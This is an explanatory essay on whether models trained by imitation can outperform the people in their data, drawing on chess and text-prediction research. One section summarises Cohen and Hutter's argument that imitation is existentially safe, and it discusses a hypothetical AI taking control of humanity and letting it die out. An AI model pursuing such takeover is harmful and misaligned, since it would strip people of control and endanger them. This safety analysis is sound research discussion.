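# Do language models exceed the skill of the people whose data trained them? Evidence from games and text prediction

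## What imitation training teaches, and what it means to exceed the demonstrators

A language model learns by predicting text that people have written. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts the model until those probabilities fit what people wrote next. Programs that learn chess or Go from recorded games work the same way, with moves in place of words. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model called ChessFormer only on games by online players rated below 1000, and with the right setting it plays at about 1500. That is stronger than one would expect from a program that learned by copying those players. The question is whether this result is specific to weak chess players or holds more generally when programs learn from people.

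The *demonstrators* are the people or programs whose recorded moves, answers or texts a model learns to predict. *Imitation training*, which games researchers often call behaviour cloning, means training a model only to give high probability to what the demonstrators did next.

### The loss, and the average it leads to

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token that could come next the model computes a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of the mismatch, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out, is the cross-entropy loss:

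loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole data set.

Suppose a chess position has three possible moves, where A is good and B and C both lose. Ann plays A 40% of the time and B 60%. Ben plays A 40% of the time and C 60%. If each supplies half the games that reach this position, the record shows A in 40% of cases, B in 30% and C in 30%. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average cross-entropy loss of 1.089. A model that gives A 0.8 and each losing move 0.1 would play far better chess, but its average loss is higher, at 1.471, because 60% of the recorded moves are ones to which it gave only 0.1. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, regardless of how good the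 moves are.

Zhang and colleagues write the general result for *k* demonstrators who all face the same situations equally often. With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, the best learner's probability for answer *y* in situation *x* is the plain average of theirs:

p(y | x) = (1/k) × [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + pₖ(y | x)]

Real data are uneven because people write more about some things than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights each demonstrator by the probability that they, rather than someone else, produced an example in that situation. If Ann supplies three quarters of the games that reach the position above, the average becomes 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C, so B, a losing move, is now the most common.

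The average is also an idealization, because most chess positions after about the fifteenth move appear only once even in a very large collection of games. The network has no move frequencies to match in these positions, so it has to generalize from similar ones. How well it generalizes depends on the network as much as on the demonstrators.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the predictor's first guess is what actually came next. In the example with equal shares the best possible first guess is A, which is right 40% of the time, and no predictor can do better on that position, however strong it is at chess. So a low top-1 accuracy may mean a poor predictor or simply demonstrators who vary a lot. It is a measure of agreement with the demonstrators. (Zhang and colleagues use a similar label for something else, the share of moves that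 agree with the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish, which is a measure of quality.)

Perplexity takes into account all the predictor's probabilities, not just its first guess. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better, and it is roughly the number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing among. For the ideal predictor in the example, it is e^1.089, or 2.97, which is hardly better than choosing at random among three options. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of models that tokenize text differently. Because perplexity is averaged per token, a model that splits the text into more, smaller tokens can have a lower perplexity while assigning the same probability to the whole text.

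### Temperature

Once training is over, somebody still has to decide how to pick an answer from the model's probabilities. The standard control is the temperature, *T*. The software divides every logit by *T* before converting the scores into probabilities, which comes to the same thing as raising each learned probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / [sum of p(z)^(1/T) over all options z]

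At *T* = 1, the model plays A 40% of the time, as often as Ann and Ben do. Setting *T* = 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, and the shares become 0.90 for A and 0.05 each for B and C. At 0.001, the setting behind ChessFormer's best results, the model almost always plays A. The training is the same in all three cases, yet the model goes from the level of its demonstrators to well above it.

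This works because Ann and Ben make different mistakes. A low temperature favours the most common answer in the data, which is not always the best one. In the lopsided version, where Ann supplies three quarters of the games, a model with a temperature near 0 plays the losing move B every time and does worse than either Ann or Ben.

(Readers who check the paper by Zhang and colleagues will find a slightly different formula, with the probabilities themselves where the logits should stand. It has the same limit as *T* approaches 0, and their proofs need only that limit, but at *T* = 1 it does not return the learned probabilities.)

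### What a chess rating means

Elo and Glicko-2 ratings are computed from game results, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A difference corresponds to an expected score per game, with a draw counted as half a point. In the conversion table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), a player with a 200-point lead should score 0.76 and a player with a 500-point lead 0.96. The site Lichess, which supplied ChessFormer's training games, uses Glicko-2 on much the same scale. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) gives an expected 75% of wins for a 200-point lead. A player rated 1500 would therefore take nearly every point from a player rated 1000.

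This is still an improvement from one modest level to another. New Lichess players start at 1500, and the median stays close to that, according to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*. In the data behind *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the mean rating was 1525, and only 5% of players were rated below 1000. ChessFormer's demonstrators thus came from about the bottom 5% of Lichess players, and the model reached the level of a typical player.

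A claim that a model has outplayed its demonstrators is only as reliable as the link between its rating pool and theirs. Lichess explains that a rating only places a player among opponents in the same pool, so ratings from different pools are not comparable. FIDE does not publish ratings below 1400. Computer players make comparison harder. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered one neural network on Lichess twice, and it earned 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. They offer three possible reasons for the gap. People resign lost positions that a program would play on and sometimes save; humans and programs seldom meet, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart; and programs may punish an occasional tactical slip more reliably than people do. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a rating of 2505 for the same network,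 from games against Stockfish at a nominal strength of 2000. The ranking of models can also change between tests. A sibling network half the size was weaker in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues but stronger in those of *CHSM8*.

### A definition of exceeding

Zhang and colleagues define exceeding the demonstrators, which they call "transcendence", with a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) that scores answer *y* in situation *x*. The skill *R* of a person or a model is the average reward over a chosen set of test situations, and over the different answers that person or model might give in each. A model exceeds its demonstrators when

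R(model) > max[R(demonstrator 1), …, R(demonstrator k)]

In the example, with a reward of 1 for the good move and 0 for the others, Ann and Ben both have a skill of 0.4. The model's skill is also 0.4 at *T* = 1, but it rises to 0.9 at *T* = 0.1. The model cannot beat them at *T* = 1, since Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the plain average can never beat the best demonstrator.

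A model exceeds a demonstrator if it scores higher than that person's average, which includes their bad days. It can do this just by blundering less often, without finding any move that the demonstrators would have missed. The result also depends on the test. Suppose a model knows law as well as the one lawyer in its data and cryptography as well as the one cryptographer. It would outscore both people on an exam that mixes the two subjects, but only tie with the lawyer on a law exam.

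For ordinary text nobody can apply the definition directly, because nobody has a list of the millions of authors, let alone their test scores. Researchers compare models with whichever people they can recruit, and the comparisons differ in how much they demand. Cunningham's essay *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) separates four grades. Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate two quantities. Ann gets the first exactly right and is 4 too high on the second. Ben is 6 too high on the first and 2 too low on the second. Measuring error as the average of the squared misses, as Cunningham does, gives these bars:

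| Grade | The model's error must be no larger than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | 14 |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | 5 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 8 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | 2 |

The strong grade matches the definition by Zhang and colleagues, except that theirs does not count a tie. Either medium or strong can be the harder grade to reach. Here the averaged answer beats Ann, the better of the two, because her error and Ben's partly cancel on the second question. Had Ben been 2 too high instead of 2 too low, the averaged answer's error would be 9, and Ann's error of 8 would be harder to match. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach the first three grades by averaging out noise and by answering each question as the relevant specialist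 would, but that the fourth needs more, such as combining facts that no single person knows all of.

The super-strong grade mixes knowledge with luck. If a few dozen people guess at random on a four-option question, at least one will almost certainly be right, and a model cannot beat a perfect score. The grade is most informative on questions that people are unlikely to get right by luck.

### Which evidence can reach which grade

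Chess models trained on human games can meet the strong grade, because a cap on the ratings in the data limits how skilled the best demonstrator can be. But a rating averages over whole games, so it cannot show whether the model found moves beyond every demonstrator. When a network copies a single chess engine, there is only one demonstrator, so the four grades are the same.

A model that beats people at guessing the next word can reach the weak, medium or strong grade, depending on whether researchers compare it with the average volunteer, the volunteers' pooled guesses or the best volunteer. Both the model and the volunteers are predicting text that someone else wrote. The author's own next word counts as correct by definition, so these contests cannot show that a model writes better than the author.

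Forecasts of results that nobody knew when the training text was written come closest to the super-strong grade, but only if the comparison includes the best human forecast for each result. Beating the average expert meets only the weak grade, even if the experts are highly skilled. Abilities that appear only in larger models don't meet any grade by themselves, because the comparison is with smaller models. They are relevant to whether a model can combine skills in ways its sources did not.

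Some tests cannot measure superhuman skill. Cunningham points out that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth. If the people who labelled a photograph missed the dog in it, a model that detects the dog loses a point. Games such as chess avoid this problem because the rules determine who wins.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The chat models that most people use have had more than imitation training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and becomes a base model. In the second, instruction tuning, it learns to reproduce good responses to questions and commands, using the same cross-entropy loss. This is still imitation, as Cunningham also notes, but of a smaller and different group of demonstrators. They are often paid writers, who may know less about a specialist subject than the people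 who wrote the pretraining text.

In the third stage, people compare two responses and mark the better one. Developers then use reinforcement learning or a related method to adjust the model toward the kind of response people prefer. Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for its own attempts. It can make an answer more likely even if no demonstrator ever gave it, provided the model produces that answer at least occasionally and the answer scores well. Self-play, in which a game program improves by playing against itself, is reinforcement learning with the result of the game as the score.

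A chat model that outperforms experts may therefore owe its advantage to any of these stages, and we can't tell which from its final score. Base models provide clearer evidence about imitation, as do programs like ChessFormer that never trained on games they played themselves.

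## The view that imitation is capped at the demonstrators

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who invented several standard reinforcement learning methods, think that imitation alone will not take a model much beyond human ability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level" but "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks".

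Silver and Sutton's main reason is that human data cannot contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what people already know. In their example from the history of physics, a model that learned to reason from the people of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved on from each way of thinking by running experiments, which a model that only imitates cannot do. Silver and Sutton would rather have models learn from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

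Silver and Sutton put the limit at existing human knowledge, which is much higher than the skill of the best single demonstrator. A model could pool what many people know and outscore each of them without passing that limit, so models could exceed their demonstrators even if Silver and Sutton are right. Their phrase "impenetrable ceiling" refers to the later stage of training in which people judge the model's answers. A model that learns to satisfy human judges cannot discover a strategy that the judges undervalue.

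Sutton was blunter in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that language models have no goal, so nothing in their training makes one answer right and another wrong. In his view, they learn what a person did in a given situation, with the implicit suggestion that they should do the same. Patel objected that predicting trillions of words must require a model of the world. Sutton answered that language models only mimic people who have such a model, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He came closest to a strict cap when Patel suggested that AI systems might one day design better ones. Sutton replied that teachers who are not already superhuman won't pass on superhuman knowledge.

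The distinction between what a person would say and what will happen is less clear in training text than in conversation. A laboratory report gives the result after the method, so to predict the reported result, a model has to predict the outcome of the experiment, regardless of who wrote the report. Sutton also appeals to history, in which methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that learn from experience and use more computation. But he told Patel that this is an observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70.

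In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Sergey Levine (2022), who works on reinforcement learning and robotics, attributes the problem to the training objective. He describes a language model as a model of which buttons people press on their keyboards. It gives the right answer to a maths problem a higher probability than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often. Training therefore encourages answers that look human as much as answers that are correct. Even without a specific incentive to be correct, a model might still become very good at maths as a side effect of predicting people well. Levine does not think the data impose a cap either. He argues that a method could outperform everyone in the same records by learning which actions lead to success.

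### The argument that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter base a safety argument on a cap of this kind. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents.

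Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments that an advanced imitator could still cause extinction, and some of their answers bear on skill in general. One of the arguments, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that a capable predictor can easily distinguish human behaviour from optimal behaviour. Training should encourage this distinction, since a model that played perfect chess would incur a high loss when predicting weak players' moves.

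Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a human doing maths or planning must contain the ability to do maths or planning. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting humans requires the human kind of planning, which they describe as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and not the kind that would use every available resource to reach a goal.

The clearest example offered for this view is a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. Suppose a model continues the story as a human author would. The author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so the plan in the story would not work, and a model that faithfully imitates the author would not produce a better one.

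Cohen and Hutter's argument does not require that a model's skill be capped at that of its best demonstrator. A model could beat everyone in its data at chess and still be nowhere near controlling humanity. But the argument does require the model to imitate people faithfully, which depends partly on how it is run. At a low temperature, ChessFormer's results alone would distinguish it from the players it learned from. Their premise of faithful imitation is therefore weaker for a model run this way, although stronger chess is not in itself dangerous.

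### The proof and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues give the cap a precise form in their Proposition 1. Suppose three chess players find the right move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A model learns from all three equally and then draws its moves from the probabilities it has learned. Each time it moves, the effect is the same as picking one of the three players at random and letting that player choose. Its score is therefore

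R(model) = (50% + 60% + 70%) / 3 = 60%

The same holds for any number *k* of demonstrators:

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(demonstrator 1) + … + R(demonstrator k)] ≤ max[R(demonstrator 1), …, R(demonstrator k)]

The first step works because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a bad move to a good one always adds the same amount to the score, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores. The second step holds because an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. The model ties with the best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good. Adding a stronger player raises the model's score but still leaves it below the best demonstrator's. A fourth player who finds the right move 90% of the time would lift the model to 67.5%, but the best demonstrator would then score 90%.

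The proof is correct, so the question is how well its assumptions fit real models.

**Temperature 1.** At lower temperatures the model's score is no longer the average of the players' scores.

The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the answer in every situation. It still holds if some demonstrators supply more answers than others, as long as each one's share of the answers is the same in every situation. For example, if the 70% player supplied half the moves in every situation and the other two supplied a quarter each, the model would score 62.5%, which is still below 70%.

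A model can still beat every demonstrator if each one's weight in the data changes with the situation. Suppose Ann finds the right move in 90% of openings and 30% of endgames, and Ben does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If Ann supplied 80% of the opening moves in the data and Ben 80% of the endgame moves, a model sampled at temperature 1 would beat them both, finding the right move 78% of the time in each phase (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it to future work. It probably matters little in chess, where the same people play openings and endgames, but it may matter more in text, because writers choose their subjects.

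**A perfect fit.** Real networks only approximate the average, and the error could push the score in either direction.

The proof assumes that every situation, including those used for testing, has some chance of appearing in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that to deal with reasoning, or with new combinations of known pieces, they would have to drop the assumption that training and test conditions match.

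The proposition scores one answer at a time, so it might seem not to cover longer pieces of work. Suppose an exam has two questions and passing requires getting both right. Ann always gets only the first right and Ben only the second, so neither ever passes. A model that imitated them on each question separately would get each right half the time and pass a quarter of the time.

But each answer a language model writes depends on what it has already written. After a right answer to the first question, the only matching papers in its data are Ann's, so it continues as Ann would and gets the second question wrong. At temperature 1, an ideal model that uses the whole text so far produces each complete paper exactly as often as the demonstrators did, so the cap applies to complete papers as well.

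The same sensitivity to context lets users partly control which demonstrators a model imitates. Levine notes that people get better code when they begin a prompt by claiming to be an expert Python programmer. Under the proof's assumptions, this can raise a model from the average towards the level of the best programmers in its data, but not past them.

### Small errors that compound

Proposition 1 compares the model and its demonstrators on the same situations, but in a game, a model's mistakes affect which situations it faces next. One mistake can lead to a position the demonstrators never reached, where the model has learned little and is more likely to make another.

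Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a model departs from the demonstrator with probability ε at each step, and each bad step loses at most 1 point, the model can do worse than the demonstrator by up to ε*T*² points over *T* steps. If ε is 1% and the model never recovers from its first mistake, it makes on average about 7 bad moves in a game of 40 moves and about 25 in a game of 80. A model that recovered immediately would average 0.4 and 0.8.

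Foster, Block and Misra (2024) replied in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* with a more favorable result for models that train on the logarithmic loss, as language models do. Summed over a game, this loss measures how well the model predicts the whole game, so each recorded game provides evidence about a departure from the demonstrators' play at any point in it. They show that the number of recorded games a model needs does not have to grow with their length, provided that the total reward for a game stays within a fixed range and the set of strategies the model chooses among does not become more complex as games get longer. Using the same network at every move helps meet the second condition.

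Chess meets the first condition because a game is worth at most one point, however many bad moves it contains. In the 40-move example, the model departs from the demonstrator in 33% of games, so on average it can score at most 0.33 fewer points per game than the demonstrator.

Compounding error is therefore a weaker objection to language models than the quadratic bound suggests. It also doesn't address whether a model can exceed its demonstrator. The bound concerns how far a model might fall below the demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues, in their reply, describe when it can come close to matching them. They also assume that the network can represent what the demonstrator does, which is doubtful if the demonstrator was thinking hard.

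### Moves without the thinking behind them

A chess record contains the moves but not the reasoning behind them. A strong player may spend ten minutes comparing variations before choosing a move, while a network trained on these records has to find the same move with a fixed amount of computation. If it cannot reproduce the calculation, it can only learn which moves such players tend to choose in positions that look similar. It will then make mistakes mostly in positions where the calculation mattered, and training on more games of the same kind may not help much.

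In a later essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine suggests that language models may be carrying out an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", which yields a crude copy of human thinking, rather than learning how the world works as people do. He thinks this would explain why models that predict video have not matched those that predict text, since text already contains the products of human thought. On this account, a language model picks up what people have worked out but not the way they learned it, and it would need something like that learning process to go further.

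This explanation is plausible but untested. The missing thoughts also don't have to limit a network's skill, because a network that sees only the moves could find a better way of choosing them than the player used. Networks that learned Go from human games provide some evidence on this. Text also leaves out less than game records do, because people often write out their reasoning in proofs and worked solutions. Silver and Sutton would answer that a model that copies written reasoning also copies its flawed assumptions, and that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for computation.

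### What the rival views deny

People who think that pooling many demonstrators beats each of them can accept the mathematics of Proposition 1, but they deny that its assumptions describe the models people use. Developers can lower the temperature, and specialists write a large share of the text on their own subjects, so the demonstrators are not weighted equally. Those who expect a model to combine facts that no single person knew also deny that the test has to resemble the training data.

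The view that predicting people takes more skill than they have can be true even if all these assumptions hold. On this view, a model's imitations don't show everything it can do. Proposition 1 concerns only the scores of answers a model gives while imitating. A network that can predict both a master's moves and a beginner's blunders may encode more knowledge of chess than its average move shows, in which case the difficulty is getting it to use that knowledge. The proof does not apply to training on success, which drops the imitation objective.

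## The view that pooling many people beats each of them

People who learn the same game or subject don't all know the same things or make the same mistakes, so a model that learns from all of them might do better than any of them. Proposition 1 rules this out only for a model that draws its answers from an unweighted average of its demonstrators. It doesn't apply if a developer has the model give its most likely answer. It also doesn't apply if well-informed people write more about what they know, because the average then gives them more weight on those topics. Abreu and colleagues call the first case denoising and the second selection.

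In a blog post about their work, Zhang and colleagues explain denoising with a story. A man who has never played chess faces a 1400-rated opponent in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. Before each of his moves, everyone shouts a suggestion, and he plays the loudest one. Each spectator sometimes blunders, but rarely when most of the others do, so the novice plays better than any one of them would.

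### When the likeliest answer beats the best demonstrator

Proposition 2 concerns a model at temperature 0, which always gives the answer with the highest learned probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that this model scores higher than the best demonstrator if and only if the same model does so at every temperature below some threshold. As the temperature falls, the probability of every answer except the most likely one shrinks toward zero, so the model's score approaches its score at temperature 0. If that score is above the best demonstrator's, so are the scores at temperatures close enough to 0. The paper uses an unusual temperature formula, which at temperature 1 would turn learned probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 into 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, but this doesn't affect the proof, which relies only on the limit.

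Zhang and colleagues describe this limit as a majority vote among the demonstrators, which is slightly loose. The winning answer only needs more support than each of its rivals, and each demonstrator supports every answer in proportion to how often they give it. Neither Ann nor Ben plays the good move A most often, so neither would name it if asked for their most frequent move. The model still picks A because A has the highest total when it adds up how often they play each move.

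Whether the most likely answer is good depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that in a chess position, 40% of the recorded moves are the right one and six bad moves account for 10% each. A model at temperature 1 picks the right move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near 0 it almost always does.

Now suppose the 60% all make the same tempting blunder. The average player is as good as before, and so is the model at temperature 1. But at temperature 0.5 the model finds the right move only 31% of the time, and near 0 it blunders every time.

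A real test mixes both kinds of position. If every player is right 40% of the time in every position, a model near temperature 0 beats them all as long as more than 40% of the positions are of the scattered kind. But if the correct moves always came from the same people, those people would have perfect scores and the model could at best tie with them. Denoising therefore works only if the players are inconsistent or different players are right in different positions.

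### One noisy expert, or several partial ones

Proposition 3 shows that denoising requires varied errors, but they can all come from one person. Suppose an expert picks a legal move at random on 90% of turns and plays the best move on the rest. If there are 30 legal moves and only one is best, the expert plays it 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model that learns from this expert therefore plays perfectly at temperature 0. Real players' errors are harder to remove this way, because people tend to choose bad moves that look good.

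In Proposition 4 there are several experts, each of whom is always right in one field and guesses at random in the rest. Take ten experts, ten equally common fields and questions with four options. Each expert scores 32.5%. On any question one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so the average gives the right option 32.5% and each wrong one 22.5%. The model scores 32.5% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. (The test has to include at least two of the fields, since otherwise the model would only tie with the specialist.)

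These proofs assume unlimited data, and the margins can be tiny. With a thousand such experts, the right option would lead by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a learner with no other information would need millions of answers to the same question to detect that lead reliably. Random guessing by people who know nothing does less harm than a shared mistake, but it still increases the amount of data a learner needs.

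Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea outside chess. They had five simulated experts sort points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted copy of the correct rule, and trained a simple model on 10,000 of the labels. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot from one another and the temperature was low. In a second test, lower temperatures improved existing language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. This is weaker evidence because it compares each model only with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text.

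Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that denoising provides no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise. In all these examples, somebody already gives the right answer some of the time.

### A test with invented facts

It is hard to know what each writer of ordinary text believes, so Abreu and colleagues invented a world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. This world contained about 25,000 people, places and things and 54,500 facts linking them, none of which a model could have learned earlier.

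They then created simulated experts. In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same fraction of the facts. For each remaining fact, the expert believed a false version with one name swapped for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The experts wrote short paragraphs listing what they believed. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on ten million of these paragraphs and then tested on completing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

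With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the correct name, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

The number of experts matters because each expert repeats the same false beliefs every time, so more paragraphs by the same people would not help. With only five experts who each know 20% of the facts, there is a 33% chance that none of them knows a given fact. When somebody does know it, that person is often outnumbered by experts who are wrong.

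The demonstration is clean, but Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's errors independently, which is the most favourable case for pooling. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and propose selection as the solution.

### Selection

Proposition 1 assumes that each demonstrator supplies the same share of the data in every situation. Selection relies on these shares varying between situations. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so a model that predicts the next sentence about a contract is mostly predicting what lawyers would write.

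Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues gives a condition for two demonstrators, *a* and *b*. Let r(a) be the expected reward of *a* in a given situation, and g(a) the probability that an example of that situation came from *a*. A model at temperature 1 can beat both only if

average over test situations of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

In words, whoever is better in a situation must also tend to supply more of the data there. The derivation takes two steps. In each situation the model scores g(a) × r(a) + g(b) × r(b), and since the two shares add up to 1, its lead over each demonstrator is

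lead over *a* = g(b) × [r(b) − r(a)]

lead over *b* = g(a) × [r(a) − r(b)]

The model beats both only if both leads are positive on average, and adding them gives the condition. The same two lines show why the ceiling holds under the old assumption that g(a) and g(b) never change. The average leads then have opposite signs, so the model can't be ahead of both.

In the earlier example of openings and endgames, whoever is better in a phase leads by 60 percentage points in both skill and share of the moves. The product of the two leads is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both phases, so the condition holds.

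The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Ann were right 90% of the time everywhere, Ben 50%, and Ann supplied 80% of all moves, the product would be 0.24, but the model would score 82%, below Ann's 90%. A model can beat everyone through selection only if people have different strengths. Even then, at temperature 1 it can't beat the best person in any given situation, because its score there is an average of everyone's.

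To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert a different level of accuracy in each. Overall, an expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. A setting called α controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy *s* in a field wrote down each fact there with probability

α × s + (1 − α)

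At α = 1, experts never write about fields where they know nothing, but at α = 0.8 they write down a fifth of their beliefs about those fields. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy in both versions, and accuracy rose steadily as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

Even small departures from α = 1 let in many errors. Experts who knew 1% of the fields perfectly and nothing about the rest would write about 20 false statements for every true one at α = 0.8, and about 10 at α = 0.9. A model that still finds the truth in such data must also be relying on the errors being scattered. The experiment doesn't test the shared misconceptions that motivated it, because its experts again made their errors independently.

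Cunningham reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which two people each observe the answers to different questions. If they write down only what they observed, a computer that learns from both does better than either. He conjectures that if they also write down their guesses about everything else, the computer averages their beliefs and does worse on the questions that one of them had seen answered. He thinks language models work as well as they do only because people mostly write about what they know.

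This is probably true of hydrology and contract law, but on some subjects the people who say the most are the least accurate. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. A model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

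### Five ways to beat the people in the data

Cunningham lists five ways a model that imitates people could outperform them. Two are denoising and selection under other names. A third matches what Abreu and colleagues call generalization, in which a model combines what different people know into an answer none of them had.

| Mechanism | How the model gets ahead | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
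| Noise | People's errors differ, and a consistent answer removes much of the variation | Denoising |
| Specialization | People write mostly about what they know | Selection |
| Interpolation | The model fills the gaps between what different people know | Generalization |
| Priors | The model starts with different expectations and finds a pattern that people missed | Outside it |
| Tacit knowledge | The model learns judgments that people can make but can't explain | Outside it, and needs a further step after imitation |

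The match on noise is only approximate. Cunningham has numerical estimates in mind, and the natural way to pool those is to take their mean. Suppose the true value is 106 and five people estimate it as 80, 90, 100, 130 and 130. Their mean is 106, but a model that has learned these frequencies outputs 130, the most common answer, at temperature 0. To get the mean, someone would have to draw many answers from the model and average them.

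Interpolation is harder to demonstrate. Cunningham gives the example of translating between two languages when no living person speaks both, but he knew of no confirmed case. Abreu and colleagues found that, in the invented world, joining facts from different experts was much harder for a model than denoising or selection.

Cunningham's example of priors is a model trained on many astronomical records containing a cycle nobody has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model may give the astronomers' mistaken answer, because that is what people write in reply to such questions. If the user instead gives it the start of an observation report for that date, the model may complete the report with the true position. Cunningham had no clear case of a language model doing this either. Abreu and colleagues likewise say their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

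People often have tacit knowledge of quality: they can recognize persuasive writing or a good picture without being able to produce one. A model that accurately predicts their judgments contains that knowledge, and developers can use the model to search for work that people would rate highly. This search goes beyond imitation training, as does reinforcement learning that uses the predicted ratings as the score.

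### One flawed teacher

So far the model's knowledge has come entirely from the demonstrators it is trying to beat. Researchers at OpenAI studied a different case, in which a capable model learns a task from a single weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the gap between the two that the student closes:

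share recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the comparison model 90%, the share is 50%.

When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident, even when it disagreed with the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on chess puzzles, the students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, and on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

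The student exceeded its teacher, but this doesn't show that it broke the ceiling without pooling, because it may not have exceeded everyone whose writing it had read. It had already learned from a huge amount of human text, much of it by people better at these tasks than the teacher, and the teacher's labels mainly indicated which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier exposure may have made the task artificially easy.

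The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's labels more closely. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data a student would imitate its teacher perfectly and so do no better than the teacher. The idealized average of Proposition 1 implies the same for a single demonstrator. However, larger students copied fewer of the errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

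Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found evidence that pooling partly explains how student models can beat their teachers. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the students began with an average accuracy of 75.1%. Their smaller teachers, which had trained on the tasks, averaged 4.1 points higher. After learning from the teachers, the students improved by 7.4 points on average, which put them ahead of the teachers.

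The gains were larger where teacher and student made different mistakes. On test questions that the teacher got right but the student would have got wrong even after training on correct answers, the students were right 42% of the time. They had picked up some of the teachers' knowledge and combined it with their own. The link between different mistakes and larger gains is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say they haven't shown that the difference caused the gains.

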